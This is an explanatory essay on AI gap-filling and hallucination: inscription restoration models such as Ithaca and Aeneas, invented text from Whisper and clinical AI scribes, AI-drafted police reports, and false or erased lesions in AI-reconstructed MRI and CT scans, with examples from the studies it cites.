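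Aeneas's developers present its output as a starting point for research. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Yannis Assael, one of its creators, calls it "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty." The writer Jason Colavito, whom Whalen interviewed for The Debrief, agrees that it can suggest useful lines of research but points out that "useful" does not mean accurate. Both sides agree that a person should check the suggestions. The history of human restorations is a better guide than any accuracy test to what happens after someone accepts one.

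### How a guess entered Draco's law

In the seventh century BC, the lawgiver Draco gave Athens a homicide law. The Athenians had it carved on stone again near the end of the fifth century, and most of that copy is badly damaged. Harris (2016), in *The Nature of Self-Defense in Draco's Homicide Law*, traces what happened to one gap in the copy.

In 1867 the German scholar Ulrich Köhler proposed, without giving an argument, that line 33 referred to someone "starting unjust blows", which would suggest a rule about self-defence. In 1898 Engelbert Drerup objected that the phrase came from a set of model courtroom speeches, in which a man accused of killing someone argues that the victim struck first and so brought about his own death. The accused man does not claim that the law gave him a right to kill.

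Ronald Stroud nevertheless adopted Köhler's restoration in his 1968 edition of the law, apparently without knowing of Drerup's objection. He also reported new letters on the stone that seemed to support it. Michael Gagarin relied on Stroud's text when he wrote in 1978 that a provision on killing in self-defence "apparently occupied" these lines, and he repeated this view in a 1981 book on Draco's law. The restoration, first proposed without an argument, was by then being used as evidence for how the Athenians thought about murder.

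Stroud's text has the phrase twice, but the stone does not preserve both "unjust" and "blows" in either place. Each time, Stroud supplied most of one word in brackets. Robert Pitt re-examined the stone in 2016, using photographs that bring out faint cuts, and could not confirm all of Stroud's letters. The letters for "unjust" are legible near the end of line 34, but the word for "blows" is not certain anywhere.

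Harris's second argument concerns the law itself. Apart from the model speeches, surviving Greek literature uses the phrase only when discussing assault. In those cases, the man who started a brawl by striking first was guilty, and the man who hit back was not. Harris thinks the defendant in the model speech was stretching this rule to cover a death. Demosthenes mentions a real trial in which a man had killed someone over an insulting blow, and the judges were split. Harris argues that they should all have voted to acquit if the homicide law had excused anyone who killed a man for striking first.

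Other scholars read some of these passages differently, and Harris can't say what the missing lines contained. But the case for Köhler's restoration is now much weaker than its many years in print would suggest. Readers could tell from Stroud's brackets which letters were missing, but not that the idea behind the restoration was doubtful. The new letters may also show how a restoration can influence what a later editor sees. An editor who expects a particular word is more likely to find it in a few worn strokes, and a reader will then take that reading as confirmation of the restoration.

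A model could easily make Köhler's mistake. "Starting unjust blows" is a fixed phrase in Greek, so a model that had learned it would tend to complete it when a few letters fitted. Someone has to know that the phrase belongs to a different law to reject that restoration.

### "History from square brackets"

The ancient historian Ernst Badian gave this problem its name in 1989, in an argument over an inscription from Philippi in northern Greece. The text records decisions by Alexander the Great about the city's land, and N. G. L. Hammond had used it in *The King and the Land in the Macedonian Kingdom* in 1988. In one passage, envoys go to Alexander, but the words before his name are lost. Hammond accepted a restoration that read "King Alexander". Some historians believed that Macedonian rulers used the title of king in official documents this early, and the restored line appeared to prove them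 right.

Badian objected that nothing on the stone required the word "king". Other words would fit the gap, such as "jointly" or a verb for travelling inland. According to Badian, all the evidence for the early use of the title came from such restorations. Historians had restored the title because they already believed it was in use, and had then cited the restored text as evidence.

Hammond replied in *Inscriptions concerning Philippi and Calindoea in the reign of Alexander the Great* (1990). According to *Alexander and Philippi* (Badian 1993), which quotes the reply, Hammond still thought the restoration "almost certain" and accused Badian in turn of building restorations on a few letters to suit a theory. Hammond also argued that "jointly" would be redundant, since an embassy always speaks for its whole city.

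In the 1993 reply, Badian pointed out that Hammond's certainty depended on an assumption about where the word "to" stood. A description of Alexander had to follow if "to" came first in the gap, but the gap could hold something else if "to" came just before his name. Badian compared this to a conjuror who forces a card on someone and then names it. The competing restorations were meant to show that more than one was possible, and Badian had never claimed that they were right. Badian also allowed that the theory about the title might be true and that a new inscription could confirm it at any time.

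That last concession makes the argument stronger, since even a correct restoration is no evidence for the theory that produced it.

In the Ithaca paper, Assael and colleagues argue that Ithaca avoids "history from square brackets" because it offers several plausible suggestions and presents none of them as certain. They respond to the worry that the model learned partly from earlier editors' supplements by describing those supplements as reasonable proposals that at least one expert had accepted.

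A list of twenty candidates would have suited Badian, and in this respect Ithaca is better than an edition that prints only one. But the list helps only while the historian is looking at it. Köhler's supplement was also just a proposal in 1867. It became harmful when later scholars built on it without going back to the reasons for it, and Ithaca's designers can't control how people later use its suggestions.

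As in the gravestone example, a model asked to check an old restoration may have learned that restoration in training. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland note that this applies to most inscriptions in Ithaca's corpus, since Ithaca was trained on about 80% of them. They released ten versions of their own restoration model, each trained without a different tenth of the documents, so that users can choose one that was not trained on the text in question. Even that version may have learned the old restoration indirectly, for instance from a commentary that discusses it.

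### A burnt scroll from Herculaneum

McGovern and colleagues have already tried an AI restoration tool, Apollo Restore, on a gap in a newly published ancient text. The text is a philosophical work on human nature from P.Herc. 1667, one of a library of papyrus rolls at Herculaneum that the eruption of Vesuvius turned into charcoal in AD 79. Researchers published it in 2026 after scanning the roll and unwrapping it digitally.

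The damaged words come just before "we are by nature". The editors had suggested two restorations, one meaning "we are by nature base" and the other "to do as is in our nature". Apollo Restore ranked a new reading first, "we are by nature diverse", and the editors' second suggestion second. The new reading was a reasonable guess, since the Greek word for "diverse" and its relatives occur 44 times in the Herculaneum papyri.

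The editors had also noted that a word earlier in the sentence might have a different vowel. When McGovern and colleagues gave the model the version with that vowel, its first choice changed to "to do as is in our nature". This is better Greek, and the researchers found that images of the papyrus strongly supported the changed vowel. They conclude that the model helped correct the published text.

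That seems fair, though the edition already listed both parts of the correction as possibilities. The model showed that they belonged together, and the images then provided evidence that the model could not. If an editor had accepted the first suggestion, "diverse", historians of philosophy would have gained an ancient statement about human diversity that depended on one doubtful vowel.

McGovern and colleagues published their proposal under the model's name and recommend that editors label such restorations as machine-made. *Automatic Suggestions of Supplements in the Herculaneum Papyri* (Del Grosso, Giannessi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage service that proposes supplements inside the software scholars use to prepare new editions. Having suggestions there saves time, but it also makes it easier to accept one without recording its source.

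Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that a supplement adopted without argument could enter the scholarly record and pass for evidence. "The danger is not that it is wrong but that it is fluent," they write. They cite no case of a model's supplement being mistaken for evidence in this way. They also take some comfort in scholars' experience with conjectures and forgeries, which dates back to antiquity. That experience is valuable but has limits. Drerup's objection to Köhler made no difference to Stroud's edition, even though it had been in print for 70 years.

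## What happens when a model writes down speech that was unclear or never spoken?

Ithaca fills only gaps that an editor has marked, but nobody marks the gaps in a recording. Speech recognition software has to determine whether a faint sound was a word, a cough or a scraping chair, and a guessed word looks the same in the transcript as a clear one. Clinics now base patient notes on such transcripts, and some delete the recording soon after.

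### How a recogniser chooses the next word

OpenAI released the recogniser Whisper in 2022, and it is still very widely used. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the sound into numbers. The other part, the decoder, writes the transcript piece by piece, and for each piece it uses both those numbers and the text it has already written. For a recording a and a transcript of n words, the probability is

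P(w₁ … wₙ | a) = P(w₁ | a) × P(w₂ | w₁, a) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, a).

The probability the model assigns to each word after the first depends on the preceding words as well as the sound. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". They also trained it to use text from before the current 30 seconds of audio, hoping this would help it with ambiguous sound.

Context often helps, but it can also override what the speaker said. In a hypothetical example, a patient with a rash says he takes Lamictal, an epilepsy drug. The conversation so far has been about athlete's foot, so the preceding words favour Lamisil, an antifungal, by 20 to 1. If the recording is clear, the sound might favour Lamictal by 200 to 1, and the combined odds favour Lamictal by 10 to 1. If a door slams and the sound favours Lamictal by only 2 to 1, the combined odds favour Lamisil by 10 to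 1. The doctor then reads that the patient uses an antifungal, when the drug he takes can cause a dangerous rash. Whisper processes sound and text together instead of multiplying two sets of odds, but the effect is similar.

When a recording is silent, the audio doesn't favour any word, so the text depends only on which words the model's training made likely. Whisper has a marker for "no speech", but Radford and colleagues found that its probability alone did not reliably identify silence, so they combined it with a measure of how probable the model's text was. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Whisper's internal activity clearly separates speech from other sounds, yet Whisper produces confident text for both.

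Whisper fills gaps with text that reflects the transcripts it was trained on. Many of those transcripts named the speakers, so early versions added names too, and these were almost always wrong. The developers stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

### How often recognisers invent speech

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues describe testing Whisper in 2023 on 13,140 short interview segments. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice and looked for added text that differed between the runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in the first run and one about egg wash in the second.

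The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because their method missed anything that Whisper invented identically in both runs. They judged 38% of the transcriptions with invented text to be potentially harmful. When one speaker hesitated while telling a story about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people".

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were a cause, since they made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly longer pauses than the rest, so pauses may be only part of the explanation.

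Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable made-up text in the same 187 segments. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but the test could not establish this because they had picked segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. By December 2023 Whisper had improved, but it still produced made-up text in 12 of the 187 segments.

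Later work found the problem in other companies' recognisers. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three recognisers from the chipmaker NVIDIA on companies' earnings calls. Annotators marked any text that matched no sound in the recording. They found such text in the output of all seven recognisers, in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. Those rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers had chosen the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most.

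The inventions were also very similar. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's inventions, and 13 words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared on all seven lists. If two recognisers both output "thank you", their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone said it. Most additions like this are trivial, but even for the recognisers with the mildest errors, more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the meaning.

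Published rates of invented text range from almost never to almost always, mainly because researchers use different recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested one version of Whisper on clips in which nobody spoke. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The test left out some safeguards in Whisper's original software, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run the model, also lacks them. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports a lower figure, 40.3% of about 301,000 runs, and notes that the same sound produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length.

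At the other extreme, *NIM4-ASR* (2026), which introduces a new recogniser, reports that four competing recognisers invented text in at most 0.014% of standard English test samples, though one of them did so in 1.8% of samples that mixed languages. Zolkepli searched existing collections for obvious failures and found them in more than half of the clips from noisy YouTube audio, but in only one in 8,000 clips from a set of carefully prepared readings. A hospital can therefore learn little from a low error rate on clean speech about how a recogniser will perform on a noisy ward.

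Developers can train a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking, but it may then leave out real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds. It also recovered only 41.1% of phrases that had actually been spoken, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli got better results by training on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This cut the rate at which the model wrote words for room noise to 2.4% and raised recovery of spoken phrases to 82.7%, though the model still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices in one set.

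OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains how to switch to two of its newer recognisers. OpenAI reports that one of its newer models produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper's second version in an internal test with noise and silence, but this relative figure doesn't show how many remain. Newer models may also omit speech. *AHELM* (2025) found that GPT-4o Transcribe, another successor to Whisper, often produced incomplete transcripts of sitcom dialogue with long pauses.

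### How the guess gets into a patient's note

Medical software adds a second stage at which guesses can enter. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers had written others. AI models flagged possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of notes, at least one flagged error survived.

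Scribes made several of these errors by filling gaps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, a scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two of the scribes recorded telephone calls as physical examinations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the rash as if someone had examined it.

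Some of these errors would be less common in a real clinic, where the software could take the patient's name and the date from existing records. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The count also depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. On a sample of the proposed errors, the reviewing model accepted 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Two clinicians checked 33 of the accepted errors and upheld 32, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they checked to be genuine. The strict count may therefore be too low, or the clinicians may have tended to accept anything already flagged as an error.

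A low error rate per sentence can still mean that a large share of notes contain an error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives figures from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of model-written notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

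Doctors who use AI scribes in practice find fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits in 2024. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and relied on memory instead of a recording, so they could have missed invented text that sounded like something they would have said.

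### After the signature

The clinician's signature is the main safeguard. Among 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. They may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem. But a reader can't tell from the file how much of the note the physician checked.

Suppose the doctor signs the chest-pain note without noticing the aspirin allergy. A nurse adds the allergy to the patient's allergy list, and the next doctor starts a new note by copying the old one. In 2022 Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half of the text in a large Pennsylvania health system's notes duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Each copy has a new date and perhaps a new signature, so a single guess can look like the finding of several doctors.

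AI scribes can pass on errors that someone else made. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which interpreters mistranslated 20 statements. Two scribes carried 55% and 60% of these errors into the note. For errors in mistranslating the patient's words, the rates were 80% and 100%. The sample is small, and a human note-taker who didn't speak the patient's language would have had much the same trouble.

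Errors have also reached patients. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports on a woman who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. *英國NHS警告* (星島日報, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a British case in which a scribe changed "no demyelination" to serious nerve damage and alarmed the patient. Both stories appeared after or shortly before a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NHS uses 27 scribes and that none is regulated as a medical device.

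Guillaud (2026), in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, notes that patients often spot the mistakes. They are good at checking their own history, but only if they see the note and understand it. These reports establish that clinicians sign notes that contain false statements, but not how often a later clinician acts on such a statement, which is the figure that would matter most for patients.

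### Checking a note when the recording is gone

Playing the recording can settle a dispute about a note, but only if the recording was kept. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Nabla's AI scribe erased its audio for "data safety reasons". The scribe used a version of Whisper and had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

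Nabla (2024) replied that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could choose to keep the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. The company had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, and its software checked each fact in a note against the transcript. Nabla (2024) also reported that, in a separate test, its model was "immune" to the specific problems Koenecke and colleagues had found.

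The privacy argument is serious because people tell doctors things they would not want on a server. The fact-checking step can catch a statement that the language model added to the note, but not one that the recogniser added to the transcript, because the note and the transcript would then agree. Nabla also relies on clinicians to review each note while they still remember the visit. It observed that users had never reported hallucination as a significant problem, but users could report only the errors they noticed.

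The policy has not changed much. Nabla still writes, "By default, we don't store audio", and it keeps notes on its own systems for 14 days unless a client chooses otherwise. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. Nebraska Medicine's *Are AI recordings saved from my visit?* says the hospital instead stores recordings securely and deletes them after a set time, so a patient who reads the note before then could at least ask someone to listen again.

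### Why clinicians use scribes anyway

Writing notes takes time that doctors could spend with patients. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, cite an NHS England evaluation of more than 17,000 encounters, which found that AI scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation and increased direct contact with patients by 23.5%. They don't dispute the figures but worry that doctors do some of their clinical thinking while writing. A doctor who writes a note from scratch may also notice that nobody heard the patient's answer about allergies.

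Larger claims about time saved are less well supported. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports that staff in a pilot averaged 6 minutes of writing per visit, compared with 14 minutes for colleagues outside it. Staff were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a comparison of two AI scribes with ordinary note-taking, which found mixed effects on time and improvements in some measures of burnout. The scribes also made clinically significant errors.

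Notes written by people also contain errors. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits. If that comparison is fair, the scribe adds perhaps 11 faulty notes per 100, which is much less alarming than 31 per 100. But the study may have counted things as hallucinations that other researchers would not, since it found them in a fifth of physicians' own notes.

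Studies disagree on whether AI scribes or people write better notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and scored the AI notes 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. A larger comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, with eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, rated the human notes higher on every measure. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found most notes from six scribes good or excellent, but no scribe was consistently free of errors. A tired doctor at the end of a clinic may well write a worse note than an AI scribe, but good organisation can make an invented detail look more trustworthy.

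### When a transcript changes what people hear

Koenecke and colleagues warn that invented words in transcripts of trials or prison phone calls could count against a defendant. Courts usually still have the recording, unlike many clinics, so a juror can compare it with the transcript. This offers limited protection, because reading the words first can change what the juror hears.

Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has studied this effect with recordings from criminal cases. One was an emergency call by David Bain, a New Zealander whose family had been killed in 1994. Years later, a detective thought an indistinct stretch of the call contained a confession to the shooting. In an experiment Fraser published with Bruce Stevenson and Tony Marks in 2011, listeners did not hear the confession until someone suggested it. Many then heard it, and they tended to keep hearing it when they learned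 more about the case. New Zealand's Supreme Court kept the disputed words from the jury at Bain's retrial in 2009, which ended in an acquittal.

Fraser's listeners were responding to a human suggestion, but a recogniser's transcript could influence people in the same way. A reviewer who reads "I shot him" in the transcript might then hear those words in the recording. Stroud may have made the same mistake when reading Draco's law. A better check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the transcript to write down what they hear. Even then, it will sometimes be impossible to tell what was said.

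AI enhancement can hide the fact that speech was unclear. Traditional filters reduce hum or hiss, whereas a generative model produces new sound that resembles clean speech. If noise has completely hidden a consonant, the model has to supply one, and the listener hears a clear word with no sign that part of it is a guess. Fraser has warned that even ordinary enhancement can make a recording sound better without making its words easier to identify correctly. Courts have begun to face the same problem with video. In 2024 a judge in Washington state refused to admit a phone video that the defence in a murder case had enhanced with AI, partly because the software had added detail that was not in the original.

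Police in the United States also use AI to draft reports. In 2024, the body camera maker Axon introduced Draft One, which transcribes a camera's audio and has a language model write a report for the officer to edit. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested software of this kind, the software wrote in one draft that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That error was obvious, but a threat from a television crime drama might have been mistaken for something a suspect said.

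The recording normally survives as evidence, so a lawyer can check a police draft more easily than a patient can check a clinic's note. It is harder to find out which words came from the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, and California has since required police to keep them. The officer's memory is not a fully independent check either. As Fraser's experiment suggests, an officer who reads a fluent account before recalling the scene may remember the account instead. A randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that the software did not make report writing faster, although saving time is the usual justification for using it.

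## When does an AI-reconstructed medical scan show something that is not in the patient?

An AI-reconstructed scan can show something the patient doesn't have, or leave out something the patient does have, when the scanner's measurements fit several different images and the model picks the wrong one. A radiologist who doubts a faint spot on a fast scan often can't check it the way a lawyer can check a police draft against the recording, because the scanner never took the measurements that would settle the question. Such errors seem to be uncommon at the scan speeds hospitals now use, but most clinical studies can't show how uncommon they are.

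### Why a fast scan leaves gaps

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner detects radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field, and a computer turns those signals into an image (Pierce, 2026, *AI Is Making MRI Smarter*). Each measurement gives the strength of one wave pattern, coarse or fine, across a whole slice of the body. A scan that is four times faster skips roughly three quarters of these measurements. Because each skipped pattern runs across the whole image, the missing information isn't confined to one part of it.

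Computed tomography (CT) builds its images from X-rays taken at many angles. To give the patient less radiation, a hospital can use fewer angles, which leaves gaps in the data much like those in fast MRI, or a weaker beam, which makes every measurement noisier. Shortening an MRI scan also helps, because the patient has less time to move and blur the image, and the hospital can scan more people in a day.

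Engineers write the measurement as

y = Hx + n

Here x is the true image as a list of pixel values, H describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, n is noise and y is the recorded data. Working back from y to x is called an inverse problem. The scanner cannot detect some changes to the image, because H turns them into zero. These changes form the null space of H.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10, without noise. The images (5, 5) and (8, 2) both fit. Their difference, (3, −3), sums to zero, so it belongs to the null space. If (5, 5) is healthy tissue and the 8 is a small bright lesion, a healthy patient and a sick one have produced the same data, and the model has to rely on its prior to choose between the two images. If lesions are rare in its training images, it will probably output (5, 5), which is correct for most patients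 but misses the lesion in those who have one. Measuring the first pixel on its own would remove the ambiguity, which a better model can't do.

Older reconstruction methods also need priors. A common prior is that neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, which would also give (5, 5). Neural networks learn their priors from real scans, so their mistakes are more likely to look like anatomy.

### Mapping what the prior added

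*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the null space to separate what came from the scanner from what came from the prior. It splits every image into a measured part, which the scanner data determine, and a null part, which the data leave undetermined. The image (8, 2) has the measured part (5, 5) and the null part (3, −3). Real scanners record some patterns so weakly that noise swamps them, and the paper counts those patterns as part of the null space too.

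They then draw two maps of a model's errors. One shows the difference between the measured part of the model's image and the image reconstructed from the data alone. If the model had output (8, 3), its pixels would add up to 11 instead of 10, and the map would show an error of 0.5 in each pixel. Developers can find this kind of error without knowing what is really in the patient, and can largely prevent it by forcing the model's image to agree with the data.

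The other map compares the null part of the model's image with the null part of the true image. If the patient is healthy and the model outputs (8, 2), the map shows (3, −3), which is the invented lesion. Researchers need the true image to draw this map, so they can use the map in experiments but not to check a patient's fast scan.

The definition can also miss a lesion that the model erases, because it counts an error only in pixels where the model put something into the null part. If the patient has the lesion and the model outputs (5, 5), the null part of its image is zero and the map stays blank. Bhadra and colleagues chose this rule so that a method with no prior could never count as hallucinating. A real network seldom leaves the null part at exactly zero, so the map would still show many erased lesions.

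They tested the maps by simulating an MRI scanner that skipped two thirds of its measurements. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that had not learned from other scans. In the adult example they present, the network hallucinated visibly less than either of them. Its advantage largely disappeared on children's scans, which came from an epilepsy surgery collection and different scanners. One false structure appeared in all three methods' images of the same brain because of noise in the measurements, not because of the network's prior.

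### Why accuracy can make a method less reliable

In 2020 Vegard Antun, Anders Hansen and colleagues published a series of tests that made many researchers distrust AI reconstruction. They used an algorithm to find the tiny changes in the measurements that would damage the image most, and several networks produced badly distorted images as a result. Some networks also did worse when they received more measurements. Later tests found that older methods were vulnerable to worst-case noise too, and a real scanner is very unlikely to produce such noise. The 2020 tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they led some of the same researchers to look for a general explanation.

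They found one in the null space, for which "kernel" is another name. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove results that apply to any reconstruction method, with or without AI. *SIAM Review* published the final version in 2025. One theorem concerns an image x and a detail d, such as a lesion, that could be added to it. It makes three assumptions:

1. The detail barely affects the measurements: the size of Hd is at most a small number δ.
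2. The method is stable: a change in the measurements changes its output by at most L times as much.
3. The method reconstructs the image with the detail, x + d, to within δ.

If someone without the detail is scanned with noise no larger than δ, the output will be within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, so the method adds a lesion that the person does not have. This is because the measurements with and without the detail, including noise, differ by at most 2δ, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The output with the detail was already wrong by up to δ, which gives the total. In the two-pixel example, δ can be zero, and any method that correctly returns (8, 2) for the sick patient must also return it for the healthy one.

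A less stable method can avoid this, but it is more sensitive to noise. Suppose the scanner measures the first pixel plus 0.99 times the second. The healthy image (5, 5) now gives 9.95, and the image with the lesion, (8, 2), gives 9.98. To reconstruct both correctly, a method must turn a difference of 0.03 in the data into a difference of 3 in each pixel, a hundredfold magnification. Noise of 0.03 could then make a lesion appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues prove in general that when two images have nearly the same measurements, a method that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable near them.

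In one experiment, they drew a thumb and a Mickey Mouse on a brain image and trained a network to reconstruct it from a fifth of the usual measurements. They designed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, so it had no effect on the measurements. When they gave the network data from the same brain without the Mickey Mouse, the network added it back. It did not add the thumb to a brain without one, because the thumb had a clear effect on the measurements. Similarly, a network would not make this particular error with a lesion that the scanner records well.

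The theorems don't establish how often two patients, one sick and one healthy, produce nearly identical data at the scan speeds hospitals use. Gottschling and colleagues argue that hallucinations "are not rare events", but their proofs support a weaker claim. Under their assumptions, random noise causes a hallucination with a probability above zero, which could still be tiny. They prove a probability close to one only for noise with a suitably chosen average. They also prove that networks which don't hallucinate can exist if the developer knows exactly which images are possible, but nobody knows this for human bodies.

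*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate how large a false detail could be for a given scan. Suppose anatomy rules out any difference of more than 2 between the two pixels. The possible images then run from (4, 6) to (6, 4), so a method whose output is anatomically possible and fits the data can't be wrong by more than 2 in either pixel. The paper proves a general version of this limit and gives algorithms for estimating it from a collection of example images, without knowing the patient's true image. However, the estimate can't account for a rare tumour if the collection contains no example of one.

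Some small false details are also provably unavoidable, both for very stable methods and for methods whose candidate images all fit the data and closely resemble each other. The second case is a reason for caution about methods that produce several images and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Added structures and erased ones

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, distinguish hallucinations that add a false structure from those that remove a real one. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but do not speak for it. When a network sharpened a low-resolution CT image fourfold, one loop of bowel became two, and a structure resembling plaque appeared elsewhere. Both looked like normal features of a scan until the researchers compared them with the full-resolution image. *Triggering hallucinations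 in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives an example of each kind from earlier work. One network added a fold to a brain, and another removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

An invented lesion may frighten the patient and lead to a biopsy, but it also prompts further tests, which will often show that nothing is there. When the reconstruction erases a real lesion, the scan gives doctors no reason to follow up, so they may discover the mistake only when the patient gets worse.

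Researchers define hallucination differently, and not every definition clearly covers erased lesions. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a hallucination as meaningful image content that the method introduced or greatly amplified and that the true image doesn't support. Blur and missing texture don't necessarily qualify. It is unclear whether an erased lesion does, since the only new content is the normal-looking tissue in its place. Kc and colleagues would count it. A hospital comparing hallucination rates for two products should therefore check which definition each company used.

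The same paper distinguishes visible artefacts, which a reader can often recognise from the image alone, from plausible but false details, which a reader can detect only by comparing the reconstruction with the true image. Radiologists have long experience with streaks from metal implants and ghosting from movement, but that experience helps much less when the reconstruction adds an extra loop of bowel.

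### How a good average score can hide a missing lesion

Developers usually score a reconstruction by its average error over the whole image, which barely changes if a small lesion is lost. Take an image of 320 by 320 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, that contains a lesion of 25 pixels. Method A is wrong by 0.02 at every pixel but keeps the lesion. Method B erases the lesion, which makes it wrong by 0.3 in those 25 pixels, but it is wrong by only 0.01 everywhere else. The root-mean-square error, a standard score, is 0.020 for A and 0.011 for B, so B scores better even though it erased the lesion.

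If the score covers only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels around the lesion, method A still scores 0.020, but B now scores 0.076. Kc and colleagues use a more refined version of this idea. They slide a window across both an AI image and a reference image made from a full set of measurements, and calculate how well each pair of matching patches agrees at each level of detail, from coarse outlines to fine texture.

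Agreement always breaks down at some level of detail, because the finest details are mostly noise. If it breaks down while the details are still fairly coarse, the method flags the patch as a possible hallucination for an expert to check. The researchers set the cut-off for flagging using patches that experts have already labelled, or a calculation like the one Bhadra and colleagues propose. A stricter cut-off catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. The method found hallucinations in images from a conventional technique as well as in AI images.

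This could help a hospital decide whether to buy a product. It can't check an ordinary patient's fast scan, since it needs the full scan that the hospital was trying to avoid.

### What clinical studies have found

Most commercial AI tools make MRI scans two to four times faster. Radiologists who reviewed the field in 2025 judged that hallucinations were probably rare at those speeds and knew of no reports from commercial tools used as recommended. Above about 24 times the normal speed, experimental networks can lose even large tumours, but hospitals don't scan that fast.

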